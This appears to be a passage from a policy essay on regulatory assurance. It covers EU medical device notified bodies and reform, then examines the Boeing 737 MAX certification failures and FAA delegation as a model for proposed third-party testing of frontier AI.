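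The number of notified bodies is also a poor measure of capacity. At the end of 2025, two of Team-NB's 41 members had issued more than 1,000 certificates each, while half had issued 68 or fewer. The number of EU notified bodies for AI could be a poor measure too, because a newly designated body may add little capacity at first.

Companies have responded to the cost and delay by offering fewer products. More than half of the EU's device companies have reduced their range, according to an EY study cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. Some of the discontinued products may have been unsafe or obsolete, but patients also lose useful devices whose sales don't justify the cost of a new certificate.

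### Deadlines and the proposed reform

From 25 February 2027, notified bodies will have to meet maximum times for each stage of their work.

| Stage | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the application and signing the contract | 30 days |
| Auditing the quality system | 120 days |
| Examining the product, normally during the audit | 90 days |
| Deciding and issuing the certificate | 20 days |

If the audit and the product examination run in parallel, the total is 170 days, less than a third of the current median. The real wait will often be longer, because a notified body can pause the time limit while the manufacturer answers questions, up to four times during the audit and four during the product examination. If the notified body misses a deadline, it must still reach a decision, and the manufacturer doesn't get a certificate automatically.

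Notified bodies must also give detailed cost estimates and publish how long their assessments take and how the final costs compare with the estimates. Publishing these figures may help more than the deadlines, because manufacturers will be able to compare notified bodies before choosing one. It could also encourage notified bodies to compete by working faster but less carefully, so authorities would have to check the quality of the assessments too.

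The Commission proposed a wider reform in December 2025 after an evaluation found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*). The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position in early December 2026 (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*).

The proposal would introduce change control plans for devices in the EU. It would also let a manufacturer or notified body refer a dispute about a device's class to a national authority, which could consult an expert panel. This process resembles South Korea's confirmation procedure for AI, except that the manufacturer would already have a notified body's opinion to contest.

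Software would be in class I by default, but Freyer and colleagues doubt that this would greatly reduce outside review. Software that informs treatment in a serious situation would still be in class IIa, as would much of the software for less serious ones. They expect class I to remain the exception, and they expect developers and notified bodies to argue about whether a product merely "informs" a doctor's decision or "drives" it.

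## The Boeing 737 MAX: a manufacturer's safety assessment accepted by the regulator

An outside notified body examines a medical device maker's risk file, but in US aviation much of the checking happens inside the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve each new type of aircraft, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

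### How the FAA certifies a design

A manufacturer has to show through analysis, tests or both that its aircraft meets the FAA's rules. For critical systems, it normally does this with a safety assessment, which lists the possible failures, rates how serious each would be and shows that the serious ones are rare enough. The FAA then reviews and accepts the assessment, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates US transport accidents.)

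The manufacturer can also extend an older certificate to a changed design. The first 737 dates from 1967 and the MAX was its twelfth derivative, so Boeing had to show compliance mainly for the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected.

US law allows the FAA to delegate compliance findings to qualified private people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated unit, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities took part in the review.

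By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

### The hazard categories

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

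Boeing had to consider what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. Engineers sort such failures into four categories, and the category determines how rare the failure has to be.

| Category | Typical effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Less control or backup, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
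| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The figures for minor and hazardous failures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, and those for major and catastrophic failures are the values engineers usually use. A fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, would fly about 1.2 million hours a year. A major failure could then happen about 12 times a year, which is tolerable only if the crew copes every time. A catastrophic failure should happen less than once in 800 years.

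Boeing rated a mistaken activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in a wider range of conditions. For the hazardous case, it assumed the aircraft would be in those conditions only one-thousandth of the time. On that assumption, MCAS could fail once in 10,000 hours and the hazardous case would still meet the limit of once in 10 million hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was not a standard way to meet this limit.

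### The four-second assumption

The ratings depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving, pull the nose back up and correct the trim (the stabiliser's resting position). Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow an existing procedure and switch off the stabiliser's motor.

FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. Boeing assumed in its design that pilots would respond within those four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing considered manageable.

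The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported these reaction times. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming, unlike pilots on an ordinary flight. A NASA study of airline pilots found substantially longer reaction times.

Boeing had evidence that contradicted its assessment. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. An engineer asked colleagues whether to raise the rating, since "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing kept the lower rating. It repeated the test result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA about it.

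The simulator tests also made the fault easier to recognise than it would be in flight. Boeing moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On a real flight, that sensor would also shake the control column and trigger airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crew would have to sort out several apparent problems at once.

### One sensor and a more powerful system

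The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also acted for the FAA asked whether this left the aircraft vulnerable to a single failure. Another engineer later told colleagues that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor was faulty, which turned out to be wrong. If Boeing had rated an MCAS malfunction as catastrophic, one sensor would not have been enough, because under FAA guidance no single failed part should cause a catastrophe.

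A separate analysis of sensor failures might have caught the problem, but it covered only the worst combination, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. As a result, nobody examined what one false reading could now do by itself.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres and limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. In March 2016, after test pilots found poor handling near a stall at lower speeds, senior managers approved a version that could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved it at 0.27 degrees a second, so under the new limit the stabiliser could move much further if pilots responded slowly.

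| Time before the pilot responds | Movement with the 0.6-degree limit | Movement with the 2.5-degree limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

A stabilizer movement of a given size has more effect at high speed, so Boeing considered high speed the critical case and did not update MCAS's safety assessment for the low-speed version. But MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot corrected it. Boeing judged repeated activations no worse than one because it assumed the pilot would fully correct each of them.

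### What the FAA's reviewers saw

About three hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

Boeing had a commercial reason to keep attention away from MCAS, because it wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. At a 2013 meeting, employees worried that presenting MCAS as new could bring "greater certification and training impact", and planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

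Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had observed the new version during test flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that the FAA knew something about MCAS, but found that the information was scattered across documents and had reached separate groups. Some certification documents still described the old version.

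The FAA at first kept the right to approve the two main safety analyses that covered MCAS. In the last months before certification, it handed both approvals to Boeing's unit, so Boeing employees decided whether their own company's analyses were good enough.

### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, one of the sensors on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely after switching off the stabiliser motor.

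The FAA responded by telling pilots, in an emergency directive, how to recognise the fault and which procedure to follow. It still relied on pilots to stop MCAS. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed in a similar way. The crew appear to have switched off the motor, but the nose was already too far down for them to hold it up easily. The motor later came back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

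### What the investigations found

The NTSB found that none of the three crews reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. It made seven recommendations, including that manufacturers consider all the warnings a fault could produce and that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots.

The House committee blamed both Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight. The committee also saw a draft FAA review, written after the first crash, that found gaps in the information from Boeing but no "noncompliances". The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned more generally that a complex aircraft can meet every rule and still be unsafe.

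Certification had given Boeing far more assurance than the developer of the CV-ranking tool gets from its own self-assessment. The FAA had accepted Boeing's assessment, and even the draft review after the first fatal crash found no breach. But certification didn't protect Boeing when the evidence changed, and the FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States three days after the second crash.

The members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This is plausible, especially if the FAA had learned of the ten-second test. But an FAA engineer who relied on the agency's own guidance could also have accepted four seconds. Official guidance can remove a developer's doubt about what is adequate and still be wrong. When it is wrong, every manufacturer that follows it makes the same mistake.

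The developer of the CV-ranking tool would make a similar assumption if it relied on recruiters to notice unfair rankings. It could test this assumption by giving recruiters 400 applications and a normal deadline, without telling them that some of the rankings were wrong.

### The redesign and the 2020 law

The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabiliser as separate safety issues. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors. According to the report, Boeing also wrote an integrated safety assessment, which an advisory board accepted.

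Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law still lets manufacturers' employees act for the FAA, but the FAA must approve each of them, and their managers may not interfere with that work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA cannot delegate findings on critical new design features until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour.

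The last two rules address the MCAS failure most directly, because they would have required Boeing to explain the system and the FAA to examine the four-second assumption. They will work only if the FAA has staff who can recognise a bad assumption.

The FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for three years from June 2025. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

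### The case for delegation

The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not recommend ending delegation. Most aviation authorities delegate, because manufacturers employ many of the specialists who understand a new design. Certifying the MAX also produced a great many long documents, and the FAA's 24 engineers had other Boeing aircraft to oversee. To take over even half the work of Boeing's unit, the FAA would have needed roughly 750 more people, and would probably have had to recruit many of them from the industry.

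Aviation's safety record also supports delegation. In the five years before the review, the world averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had one passenger death in more than ten years. This record shows that delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but it doesn't separate the effect of delegation from the effects of pilot training, maintenance or accident investigation.

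The review considered extensive delegation acceptable if the authority stays closely involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge which findings it should make itself instead of delegating to Boeing. There were also signs that some of the Boeing staff doing delegated work were under undue pressure, and company procedures discouraged them from taking concerns directly to the FAA.

### Amodei's proposal for frontier AI

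Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed modelling frontier AI regulation on the FAA. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could do the testing itself or authorise and inspect private evaluators. It could also block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

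Under OpenAI's competing proposal, the evaluator can't block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Amodei's plan doesn't let developers' own staff approve a model for the government, so it avoids the clearest conflict of interest in the MAX case. Private evaluators might still depend on developers for their fees, as in Illinois. They could also miss a danger if a developer withheld a test result, as Boeing did.

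### Whether the comparison with aircraft holds

Aviation has much better data on failures than AI does. Engineers can't observe a one-in-a-billion failure before approving an aircraft, but they can estimate its probability from the failure rates of parts such as sensors. A language model has no comparable parts. Attackers also search for the few inputs that defeat its safeguards, so a low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that they will fail.

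However, a regulator doesn't need a failure rate to block a model that has shown a dangerous ability. If evaluators could repeatedly get a model to break into well-defended networks, the regulator would have a reason to stop its release without estimating how often criminals would try. Amodei's plan would also require developers to report serious incidents promptly, which would gradually improve the data.

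The lack of settled tests is a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises OpenAI's proposal because most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor organisations it depends on don't exist yet. Amodei's plan would need them too. He argues that detailed rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, when the form of the risks was unclear, but that the risks have now arrived. That is a reason to act, but evaluators would still need a threshold for how many successful break-ins are too many.

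The best reply is that the FAA didn't wait for perfect methods either. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry found that existing ways of assessing human error were not "very satisfactory", and the FAA kept certifying aircraft. The MAX shows the danger of leaving such a weakness in place for years. An AI regulator could begin by blocking only models that fail several different tests by a wide margin. It could also publish its methods so that outsiders can find mistakes.

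Aircraft designs also change much more slowly than AI models. Boeing applied to certify the MAX in June 2012 and waited almost five years for approval, while a frontier developer may release several models in one year. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dismissed the plan as a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue US driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is true, but those industries can often wait longer for approval than an AI developer can.

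A regulator could shorten the wait by testing only what has changed, or by approving some changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices. The MAX shows the risk of testing only what has changed. Its angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, so the review of changed parts didn't cover them, even though MCAS had made a false reading far more dangerous. After a significant change to an AI model, evaluators would have to retest the whole system, including its existing tools and the people expected to stop it.
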